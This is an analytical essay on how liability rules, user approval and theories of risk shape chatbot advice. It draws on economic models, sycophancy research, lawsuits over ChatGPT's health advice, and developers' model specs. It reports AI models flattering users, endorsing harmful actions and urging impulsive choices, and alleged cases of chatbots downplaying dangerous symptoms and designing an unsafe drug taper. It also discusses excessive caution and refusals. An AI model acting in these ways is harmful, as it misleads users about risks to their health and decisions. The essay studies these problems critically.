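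*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this trade-off for professionals who use AI. In its model, a doctor chooses between a safe treatment, such as an established medicine, and a risky one, such as an operation. An AI system tells the doctor whether the operation is likely to go well, but its answer may be made up. The doctor can pay to check the answer, although checking does not catch every error. If the patient is harmed, the doctor's reputation suffers even when someone else pays the damages.

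If the doctor is liable, he checks the AI's answer and operates exactly when he should, given the system's accuracy. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because customers cannot see the investment and will not pay more for it. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest, but the doctor may then check too little and operate too often, since the developer will pay if he follows a bad recommendation.

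De Chiara and colleagues also report the opposite result, in which developer liability leads to too little risk-taking. When the developer is liable instead of the doctor, the doctor expects not to bother checking the AI's answer. He still worries about his reputation, so he avoids the AI and chooses the safe treatment. The caution here comes from the doctor, not from the developer making the AI more cautious.

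This result is hard to reconcile with the rest of their model if the system's price and accuracy stay the same. Removing the doctor's liability makes every plan that includes the operation at least as attractive to him as before, including the plan to check first, so it should not make him unwilling to check and operate.

Developer liability could still reduce risk-taking by raising the price. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) gives an example with a product such as a self-driving car. The average cost per person, including development, users' effort and accidents, is 50 without the product, 41 if everyone uses a basic version and 39 if everyone uses an advanced one. A manufacturer with no liability makes the basic version.

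Full liability makes the advanced version more profitable, but the manufacturer earns even more by charging a price that only three-quarters of users will pay. With these figures, the average cost per person is 48, which is worse than with no liability. Slightly higher development costs could stop the manufacturer from selling the product at all. Making advice expensive or unavailable is also a form of excessive caution, and tests of a chatbot's answers would not detect it.

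The best liability rule also depends on how well users understand the system. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) finds that users should bear full liability if they judge an algorithm's accuracy correctly. If they overestimate it, making the manufacturer share liability can help, partly because this limits how much the manufacturer can profit from the users' mistake. That favours some developer liability for chatbots, since many people who ask about a symptom or a contract cannot judge the answer.

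More liability does not always produce more caution. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models how doctors use an AI tool. When liability is low, they use it too often for one group of patients because they are paid for using it. When liability is moderate, they use it too little. When liability is high, the developer makes the tool equally accurate for all patients, which reduces the doctors' legal risk, and they use it too often again.

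A developer may also change what a chatbot writes for legal reasons without changing what it recommends. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) calls this "algorithmic defensive design". When an AI system acts as a doctor, its developer shapes both the advice and the record of inputs, warnings and follow-up instructions that a court may later examine. A chatbot could recommend home treatment and add that the user should see a doctor if the symptoms get worse. That may be good advice, but it also helps the developer if something goes wrong. The large share of medical answers that mention a professional is therefore weak evidence of how cautious the recommendations themselves are.

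### When users reward agreement

Developers also want users to like the answers and come back. Suppose refusing to recommend the $200 treatment would make 5% of users cancel, and each user is worth $200 in future revenue. Refusing would then cost the developer $10 per user, slightly more than the $9 it expects to lose by recommending the treatment, so the developer would recommend it.

The same calculation could lead the developer to approve a bad plan. If the treatment saved the user only $20, she would lose $30 on average by taking it, and the developer would lose about $9.90 by recommending it. If refusing still cost the developer $10, it would lose slightly less by telling her to go ahead. The desire to please users can therefore offset the fear of blame without improving the advice.

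Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The human answers came partly from advice columns and top-voted Reddit posts, which may be blunter than a friend would be.

In an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, including self-harm, deception and irresponsible behaviour.

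In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was less ready to agree. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train on such ratings will make their models more agreeable.

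*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that this training can also teach models to encourage risky actions, because encouragement scores well in short evaluations. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues do not test this directly, because they were mostly about who was right in a conflict. Agreement encourages risk only if the user already wants to take one. A sycophantic model would tell an eager user to join the start-up and a nervous one to stay where she is. This would make advice more extreme in both directions, which an average across users could hide.

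In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and was "urging impulsive actions". OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

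Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, and later admitted that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice".

The episode shows that training on approval can push a model towards recklessness, and that a developer may reverse course quickly when the result embarrasses it. Users can also object to a less agreeable model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) reports that OpenAI introduced the more muted GPT-5 in August 2025 and partly restored the previous model within 24 hours because of a backlash. But those users were complaining about tone, and a model can be warm while advising against a plan.

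*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests that the commercial pressure may be weaker than it seems. In its experiment, the ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it made people's choices more alike and, where a correct answer existed, more accurate. Making the model more sycophantic made people's choices converge less. The researchers found little evidence that market forces or users' choice of model favour more harmful kinds of sycophancy, but they caution that the effects could be worse on subjects closely tied to people's identity.

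### Which incentive is winning?

Legal advice is a useful test because many American states restrict it to licensed lawyers, which gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its models from offering it. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help into questions on topics such as immigration, bankruptcy and family law, and put them to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026.

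Of the 26,910 answers, 58.4% contained advice that the researchers classed as reserved for lawyers. Newer models gave such advice more often and recommended seeing a lawyer less often. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, but company policy seems to matter too. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 while its published principles still included an instruction to avoid specific legal advice, and released Claude Fable 5 after dropping that instruction. Haiku 4.5 gave far less specific legal advice than Fable 5.

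At least in this field, developers' wish to be useful and attract customers seems to outweigh their fear of liability. Users did not clearly benefit. Four lawyers each reviewed ten conversations and found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. The chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts, and some of their suggestions could have made migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them. A chatbot that stops refusing such questions drops one kind of excessive caution, but users benefit only if it also gathers enough information about their situation to advise them well.

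## What liability do developers face, and what do they say they aim for?

OpenAI faced a series of lawsuits in 2026 over advice from ChatGPT, but no court is known to have held a developer liable for a chatbot's advice. The people suing mostly object to advice that was too reassuring or too obliging, which gives developers a reason for caution only in some situations.

### Three suits over health advice

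Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 22 July 2026. The *Winters Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) alleges that GPT-4o told him his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious. The model allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner, move little, and start worrying only after another eight to ten episodes.

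A couple of weeks later, in July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused them. Hours before the emergency, he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it allegedly told him this was "not something dangerous".

Winters's lawyers also say the chatbot referred him to medical professionals less over time. They say it told him to consult a healthcare provider about a numb thigh in October 2024, but four months later it interpreted a prostate test result without a referral and offered to help with a treatment plan. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, adds an allegation that ChatGPT urged him to skip the rehabilitation his doctors recommended after the embolism.

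The September suit concerns a man who asked ChatGPT about treatment for his mental health. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California law by giving medical advice without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Altman over her death earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that ChatGPT helped her cut her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 mg towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors called the plan unsafe. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, her parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed the dose-reduction schedule. They also bring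 product-liability claims.

All three suits rest on allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on any of them. In a complaint, the plaintiff's lawyers select from a long record, and they can make errors. Winters's lawyers, for example, write that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about health every day, while ARY News reports that OpenAI puts the figure at 40 million.

Causation will be hard to prove even if the quoted messages are accurate. Winters had been ill for years before the embolism, and people with epilepsy can die suddenly while taking their medicine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the lower dose contributed to Wan's death. OpenAI responded to Winters that ChatGPT is not a doctor, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies"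 the matter and could hinder access to useful tools.

### Caution about the wrong danger

Winters's case is hard to describe as simply too little caution. Telling a dizzy man to stay in his recliner protects him from a fall, and a test that measured only physical exertion would rate the advice as careful. But he alleges that it also raised his risk of clots and kept him away from a doctor, which would make it a severe case of under-triage. A developer that responded by making its chatbot recommend rest more often would make this kind of harm more likely.

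Wan's parents allege recklessness more straightforwardly, as do the parents who sued in May over a fatal overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes the latter's claim that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drug use with their son, and that an updated model began coaching him in 2024. If that is accurate, ChatGPT became less cautious on a topic with obvious legal risk.

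None of these plaintiffs complains of a needless referral or a refusal, and nobody appears to have sued a developer because its chatbot talked them out of a good opportunity. Such a claim would be hard to win, because a company generally has no duty to give advice and lost opportunities are hard to prove. A needless trip to hospital is easier to prove, but recovering the hospital bill would rarely cover the cost of a lawsuit.

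The remedies Winters wants would also push OpenAI toward caution. He asks the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help, and to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health until outsiders have audited its safety. Ending a conversation protects a user only if she then calls an ambulance. If OpenAI set the trigger too low, ChatGPT would also cut off people with sore throats without helping them decide what to do.

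Other suits come from plaintiffs who never asked for the advice. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to break a settlement and file dozens of pointless motions against the insurer. The Florida Attorney General has also sued under the state's consumer protection statute, so OpenAI may face claims from governments as well as injured users.

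### Negligence

The plaintiffs rely on several legal theories, which would reward different kinds of behaviour. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable company would, and thereby caused her injury.

In principle, a negligence standard suits advice well because a court can weigh the burden that caution would have imposed. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than P × L, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

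Suppose a developer could stop its chatbot from discussing changes to prescriptions. For every million users, this ban would prevent two injuries costing $5 million each, but each user would lose help worth $15. The $15 million burden exceeds the $10 million benefit, so leaving out the ban is not negligent. Now suppose the chatbot could instead ask which drug the user takes, and insist that the user see a doctor only when stopping that drug is dangerous. If this prevented the same injuries at a cost of $1 per user, the burden would be $1 million, and omitting the precaution would be negligent. The formula can therefore require a targeted precaution even when it does not require a broad ban.

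Courts may not apply it this way, because they would have to count the benefits to users who are not part of the case. It is also unclear whose conduct they should use as the standard, since a chatbot is neither a doctor nor a medical encyclopedia. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball observes that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care even for ordinary software.

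As one compromise, Ball considers protecting companies that follow agreed industry practices. If those practices measured only harmful answers, they would reward refusals. Measuring both over-triage and under-triage would give developers reason to reduce both.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, plaintiffs do not have to prove carelessness, so someone injured by an exploding bottle does not have to show what the factory did wrong. For design defects, however, many American courts ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, which brings the test close to negligence. California also lets plaintiffs argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and Winters pleads both tests.

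The main obstacle to product liability claims is that courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. A chatbot's advice resembles the book's contents, but the chatbot itself is a commercial product that its developer can test and change.

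In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled on an early challenge to a suit over the suicide of a boy who had used the companion chatbot Character.AI. She let product liability claims proceed if they concerned defects in the app, but not if they concerned the ideas expressed in it. The case settled before trial, so it shows only that a claim about defects can survive an early challenge.

This helps explain why Winters's lawyers attack ChatGPT's memory, flattery and human-like manner as well as its medical answers. If such claims succeed, developers would have reason to make chatbots less flattering and better at noticing danger over a long conversation, neither of which requires making them more risk-averse.

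Winters also claims that OpenAI failed to warn him. He says its label, which told users that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that they should check important information, was too small and vague. The easiest response to this kind of claim is a clearer warning, which a developer could add without changing the model's recommendations. In December 2025, the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called an earlier group of claims against OpenAI, including failure to warn and unlicensed psychotherapy, "untested theories".

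### Practising without a licence

California law forbids people to practise medicine without a licence, and Winters's lawyers use this rule to strengthen his negligence claim. If someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent, a California court can presume they were careless unless they show otherwise.

The theory doesn't fit advice well because licensing rules govern who may give advice, regardless of its quality. An accurate answer about a prescription could break the rules as easily as a dangerous one, though only the dangerous one is likely to cause an injury someone could sue over. A developer that wanted to avoid any breach would make its chatbot describe treatments in general without recommending one, which would make it less useful to people who cannot get a doctor's appointment.

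The line between informing someone and treating them is also unclear. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* identifies this as a central dispute in the Winters case. A personal recovery plan based on uploaded test results looks much more like treatment than a list of causes of dizziness does.

Winters also relies on a newer Californian law that forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed person is providing the care. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism, so it probably cannot set the standard for OpenAI's conduct in 2025. It may be more useful to people who received advice later.

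### Signing the risk away

The liability waivers in developers' contracts can leave an injured user with very little. OpenAI's terms in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Winters began paying $20 a month for ChatGPT in June 2025, so under those terms he could recover only $100 for an embolism that he says made him lose his career and his home.

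Ball points out that makers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers, until courts refused to enforce them. Judges may do the same with AI developers' disclaimers, especially for serious injuries. California does not let companies contract out of responsibility for breaking the law, which gives plaintiffs another reason to allege unlicensed practice. Contracts also cannot bind someone who never signed them, such as Nippon Life.

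A developer's harm weight could fall below 1 if courts enforce the disclaimers, but one verdict could cost it millions if they don't. Ball compares the tort system to a casino in which only the luckiest win large settlements. This uncertainty may influence a cautious legal department more than the average payout does.

### Europe's new rules and America's proposals

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof that they were careless. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

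It also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A European who followed a chatbot's advice to ignore chest pain might therefore have a claim. One who put her pension into a single share because a chatbot recommended it would not, and neither would the woman who turned down the start-up. If the directive makes developers more cautious, it should do so mainly in health advice.

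Even health advice may fall outside the directive, which excludes information as such. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot that generates the same advice is defective software or merely a source of wrong information.

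In the United States, Congress has passed none of the main proposals on developers' liability.

| Proposal | Status | What it would do | Effect on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, introduced in September 2025 | Create a federal product-liability claim against AI developers | Could cover injuries from bad advice |
| RISE Act | Senate bill, introduced in June 2025 | Shield developers from some suits when professionals use their AI, if the developers publish certain information about it | Would not cover people who ask a chatbot directly |
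| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Would do little for a user who follows bad advice |

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the last of these has one Republican backer. States have gone further. Since January 2026, for example, California has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

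### What OpenAI says it wants

In its published Model Spec, OpenAI describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists three goals, which it acknowledges can conflict: making models useful to people, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". This is direct evidence that OpenAI considers its own legal exposure when it decides how models should behave, although OpenAI does not say there how much weight it gives that exposure.

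In the rest of the overview, OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool to empower people and says it wants to give them as much autonomy as is safe. It makes many instructions easy for users to override because it wants to avoid paternalism. To prevent mistakes such as a wrong medication dose, it asks models to express uncertainty and give users what they need to make their own decisions.

One OpenAI rule does favour inaction, since the model should do nothing by default when two of the most fundamental principles conflict. OpenAI wrote this for its strictest rules, which mostly prohibit things such as helping to cause catastrophes, so it should not affect a question about changing jobs. It would cause omission bias only if models learned to apply it more widely.

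For law, medicine and finance, the same document tells models to inform users without giving regulated advice, and to suggest a professional when appropriate. This largely follows the legal distinction between giving information and practicing a profession. When a user asked whether to stop taking lamotrigine, the model should have explained the danger and suggested that she see her neurologist. If Wan's parents describe the conversation correctly, the model broke OpenAI's own rule by giving a schedule for reducing the dose to zero.

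OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values on which the guidance is now based: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, within limits that OpenAI sets. The company also wants models to use more judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

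In the start-up case, an assistant following these values would find out what the user wants from the move, explain honestly how it could make her worse off, and leave the decision to her. The values do not specify a harm weight or a degree of risk aversion, so two models could both follow them and still give different advice on whether a 45% chance of success is good enough.

### What Anthropic says it wants

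Anthropic is more explicit about the risks of excessive caution. It describes them as just as real as the risks of causing harm in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It tells Claude not to add needless warnings or refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, and it hopes Claude will give frank advice out of care for the person rather than defensiveness.

For lawful activities that endanger only the user, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy. Claude should therefore help a healthy adult who wants to climb a dangerous mountain plan the climb and describe the risk honestly, but it need not recommend the climb.

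Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's behaviour could cause the company, though it says the company's interests should otherwise get no special weight in Claude's advice. Both companies have told their models to care about users' freedom and have also written their own protection into the documents that guide training. The main difference is that Anthropic warns more directly against defensive answers.

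A model may not behave as either document describes. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and the earlier triage studies found both kinds of error in models from companies that say they want to avoid them.

### Usage policies are rules for customers

A usage policy governs what customers may do with a model, so it can forbid something that the model will still do when asked. In October 2025, OpenAI's policy prohibited using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. If a business uses Claude to advise consumers in areas such as law, health and finance, Anthropic's policy requires it to have a qualified professional review the advice and to disclose that it uses AI.

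Such rules move responsibility towards the customer. A clinic that publishes unchecked answers breaks the policy, and that breach may help the developer in court. But when someone asks a chatbot about her own symptoms, usually no professional is involved, and she can't use the policy to judge whether the answer is too cautious.

Winters's lawyers say the October 2025 wording was a fundamental change that came too late for him. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, disputed similar reports at the time, writing that the rule was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. The previous policy supports Singhal, since it already restricted tailored medical and legal advice without review by a professional. The episode is therefore poor evidence that legal pressure made ChatGPT more cautious, even though the new wording sounds stricter.

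### Has legal pressure changed the models?

Several changes to chatbots came shortly before or after suits. Most have other plausible explanations, and some went towards bolder advice.

| Date | Change | Likely direction | Link to liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o | More cautious | Came before the suits described here |
| August to October 2025 | OpenAI retrained ChatGPT for conversations with people in distress | More cautious | Followed a prominent suit, but work had already begun |
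| October 2025 | OpenAI reworded its usage policy | None, according to OpenAI | Possible for the wording, but not for the model |
| January 2026 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health | More health advice | Opposite to a retreat from liability |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o | Probably less flattering | Several suits concerned this model, but newer ones had replaced it |
| Between October 2025 and June 2026 | Anthropic dropped an instruction to avoid specific legal advice | Bolder | Opposite to a retreat from liability |

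The best evidence that liability affects training is OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT in 2025. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about mental health.

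That before-and-after test compares models rather than legal conditions. OpenAI was also responding to public criticism and to its own experts' findings, and it did not attribute the improvement to the lawsuit. Any claim that the suit caused the improvement is therefore an inference from the timing. The test measured unsafe answers, so it could not show whether the new model had become too cautious with people who were not in danger.

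Longer-term trends are even less consistent with liability having a strong effect. Medical disclaimers almost disappeared between 2022 and 2025, and newer models gave more legal advice than older ones. But lawsuits over advice were rare for most of that period, so these trends cannot show how developers will react to the 2026 cases, let alone to a large verdict.

The European directive could provide a better test, because it covers injuries but not purely financial losses. Researchers could ask models released before and after 9 December 2026 the same questions about symptoms and investments. If liability matters, caution should increase more in answers about health than in answers about money, and the difference should be larger in Europe if developers adjust their chatbots by region. Many developers release the same model everywhere, so the regional comparison might find no difference even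 if the law had changed their behaviour. Researchers would also need to record what the models recommend separately from any warnings.

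## Whose attitude to risk should advice follow?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to respect users' choices, but their published values don't specify how good the odds must be before a model recommends a gamble. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes three views about which attitude to risk a person should apply when choosing for someone else. On the first view, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude, including her own. On the second, she must apply one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whoever the other person is. On the third, she must adopt the other person's attitude.

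Some arguments for these answers lose force when the person affected makes the final choice, as a chatbot's user usually does.

### One rescue and a hundred rescues

Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) considers systems that act for people, such as self-driving cars and nursing robots. Such a system may stand in for the individual who would otherwise have decided, such as the car's owner, or for whoever sets its behaviour across many cases, such as its developer or a regulator. Thoma calls deciding between these the moral proxy problem, and she shows that the answer changes how much risk the system should take.

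A system might have to choose which of two accidents to send its only rescue team to. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the first even after careful thought, and she finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. A risk-neutral system would have to choose the second even if the chance of saving three people were only 34%, because the average would still be higher, at 1.02 lives. Few people would blame a coordinator who saved one person for certain instead.

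Someone who writes a rule for 100 such emergencies faces a different choice. Always taking the sure option saves 100 people. If the emergencies are independent and each gamble has a 50% chance of success, always gambling saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%, and it is actually about 1 in 2,300, so a rule of refusing the gamble looks unreasonably cautious.

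However, the size of the advantage matters. With a 34% chance of success, the gambling rule would save fewer than 100 people about 46% of the time. Reducing that figure to 1% would take roughly 27,000 emergencies.

A popular chatbot answers so many questions that its developer, considering all users together, has a moral argument for making its advice risk-neutral. But fear of blame for rare, visible harms usually makes developers more cautious. Thoma also thinks that people who are responsible for a set of decisions have some claim to have those decisions judged from their own point of view. Laws that make developers responsible for advice would therefore strengthen the moral case for risk-neutral advice, but they would also give developers a financial reason to be cautious.

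### Why advice is different

The gambling rule is easy to defend to the people in the accidents. The choice affects four people, one at the first accident and three at the second. Someone who did not know which of the four she would be would have a 25% chance of rescue under the cautious rule and a 37.5% chance under the gambling rule. She cares only about whether she survives, so she gives up nothing to get the higher average.

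A user who leaves a job to join a start-up gives up her current salary. Suppose a million users each earn £40,000 and could join start-ups that offer an even chance of £80,000 or £20,000. If a chatbot persuades them all to switch, their total income will rise by about £10 billion a year, but about half a million of them will have to live on £20,000. Nobody will receive the average of £50,000 unless the winners share with the losers, so each user faces the same gamble as if she were the only person asking.

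The developer could try to maximise users' total well-being instead of their total income. It would then account for extra money adding less to well-being the more a person has, and the start-up and the secure job would be equally good for users with an r of 1. The argument from large numbers would rule out only what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion, the caution that remains after accounting for what each outcome is worth to the person.

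Some users are cautious in this purer sense. A user might value every doubling of her income equally (an r of 1) and also give extra weight to the worse outcome by squaring the probability of the better one, as in Buchak's theory. She would need a 71% chance of success to leave. At 60%, a developer maximising total well-being would have the chatbot tell her to leave, although she would rather stay.

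The argument also assumes that outcomes are independent. If one storm decided the result of all 100 rescues, the bold rule would save either 300 people or nobody, and would do worse than the cautious rule half the time. Advice about money often resembles this case, because a crash hurts everyone who bought shares and a recession can close many start-ups at once. A model's mistakes can also affect many users at once. If it estimates that the rescues have a 50% chance of success when the true figure is 30%, the bold rule will save only 90 people on average, and adding more cases will make the loss more certain.

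Users can also reject advice. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) observe that chatbots affect the world largely through the people who use them. Their report, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, which Rethink Priorities produced with funding from OpenAI, focuses on systems that act with little supervision. The ability to reject advice is a safeguard, but a weak one if most people do what the chatbot suggests, as participants in the UK trial said they had.

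The case for risk neutrality is much stronger when one person makes many small choices. As Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, many people would refuse a single coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would accept 100 of them. The 100 flips earn $12,500 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time. A chatbot has good reason to be close to risk-neutral about extended warranties and cheap train tickets, since the same user gets both the gains and the losses. But a user will change careers only a few times, so later gains may never make up for one bad result.

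### When the adviser does not know the user

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) describes a person choosing whether to keep a dull but stable job or join a start-up. The job is worth 4 on a scale of how good each outcome would be for her. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing and a small chance of making her rich. It is worth 4.01 to a risk-neutral person, 3.10 to someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and 4.88 to someone who gives extra weight to good ones. All three agree about the odds and the value of each outcome, and Buchak considers all three rational.

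An adviser who does not know the attitude to risk of the person asking needs a default. Buchak uses an everyday case to find one. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Either choice would be reasonable for oneself, but Buchak thinks one should give the acquaintance ice.

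She concludes that, unless we know a stranger's attitude to risk, we should choose for him as if he had the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. This default still allows some risks. A person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident has an unreasonable attitude, and heat would be the right choice if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely.

Buchak's justification is that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger explanation. If someone in intense pain asks why he didn't get ice, "it might have been a spasm" is a poor answer. But the danger of intense pain is a good answer to someone who asks why his spasm wasn't treated with heat.

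This gives a chatbot some justification for caution when it has little information about the user and cannot ask for more, for example when a company sends out automated recommendations. But if the most cautious reasonable person would want a 67% chance of success before joining the start-up, a chatbot that recommends joining only at 80% or more (an r of 3) is too cautious. The principle also does not support options that only sound safe, such as waiting at home with chest pain.

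Most chatbots can ask users how they feel about the risk, and once users have explained, the default is no longer justified. Buchak leaves some difficult details open, including whether the adviser needs to know the person's general attitude to risk or their attitude to this particular choice, and whether the adviser should defer to an unreasonable attitude. She was still developing the theory in July 2026, when she gave a conference talk offering several versions of a principle that covers both known and unknown attitudes (Buchak, 2026).

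### Is too much caution the smaller mistake?

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's default treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than depriving them of a gain. A client whose financial planner is too cautious is less likely to lose her savings, but she is also less likely to become well off, and she has grounds to complain about that. In their view, treating exposure to a loss as much worse than a missed gain already assumes a strong form of risk aversion.

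In the start-up example, the choice of whose attitude to follow can change the advice. Suppose three users have r values of 0.5, 1 and 2, the chance of success is 55%, and the chatbot must give them all the same advice. Under Buchak's default, set to the most cautious of the three, the chatbot tells everyone to stay. Thoma mentions an alternative by the philosopher Scharding, who would judge public risks by the population's average attitude. If that average is an r of 1, the chatbot tells everyone to leave.

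| User | What the start-up is worth to her as a sure income | Cost to her if everyone stays | Cost to her if everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| r of 0.5 | £48,050 | £8,050 | none |
| r of 1 | £42,870 | £2,870 | none |
| r of 2 | £34,040 | none | £5,960 |

The cautious default costs the first two users £10,920 between them, and the average default costs the third £5,960. The cautious default is therefore better only if pushing someone into an unwanted risk is at least 1.8 times as bad as talking someone out of a risk worth taking. Buchak could accept that ratio, since advice the third user would not have wanted may leave her with £20,000. But anyone who accepts it has to argue for it, because the cautious default also harms users. A different mix of users would change the figure.

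### Copying the user or declaring a setting

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design a system's attitude to risk. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude. To book her a restaurant, for example, it would need information on whether she would rather try for a table at a fashionable place or be sure of one at a mediocre place. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer chooses the attitude, and users pick the tool that suits them.

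The researchers model the second approach on the menu of funds in a pension plan. A table from Charles Schwab shows how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio with 30% in stocks would have reached about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one with 80% in stocks would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Even an inexperienced investor can compare those figures. The developer of a travel assistant could likewise publish how many flights users of its cautious and bold versions miss and how long they wait at airports.

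Nothing comparable exists for general advice, though a developer could measure how cautious each version of its chatbot is. It could report, for example, the lowest chance of success at which each version recommends a career change, and how many people with minor complaints each version sends to a doctor. Users could then see how cautious a chatbot is before relying on it.

The researchers list several compromises between these two designs. A developer could have the system copy its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is reckless, start from a default and move partway towards the user's attitude, or use different settings for different subjects. The last option suits advice well, because a user may want to take risks with restaurants and be careful with her pension.

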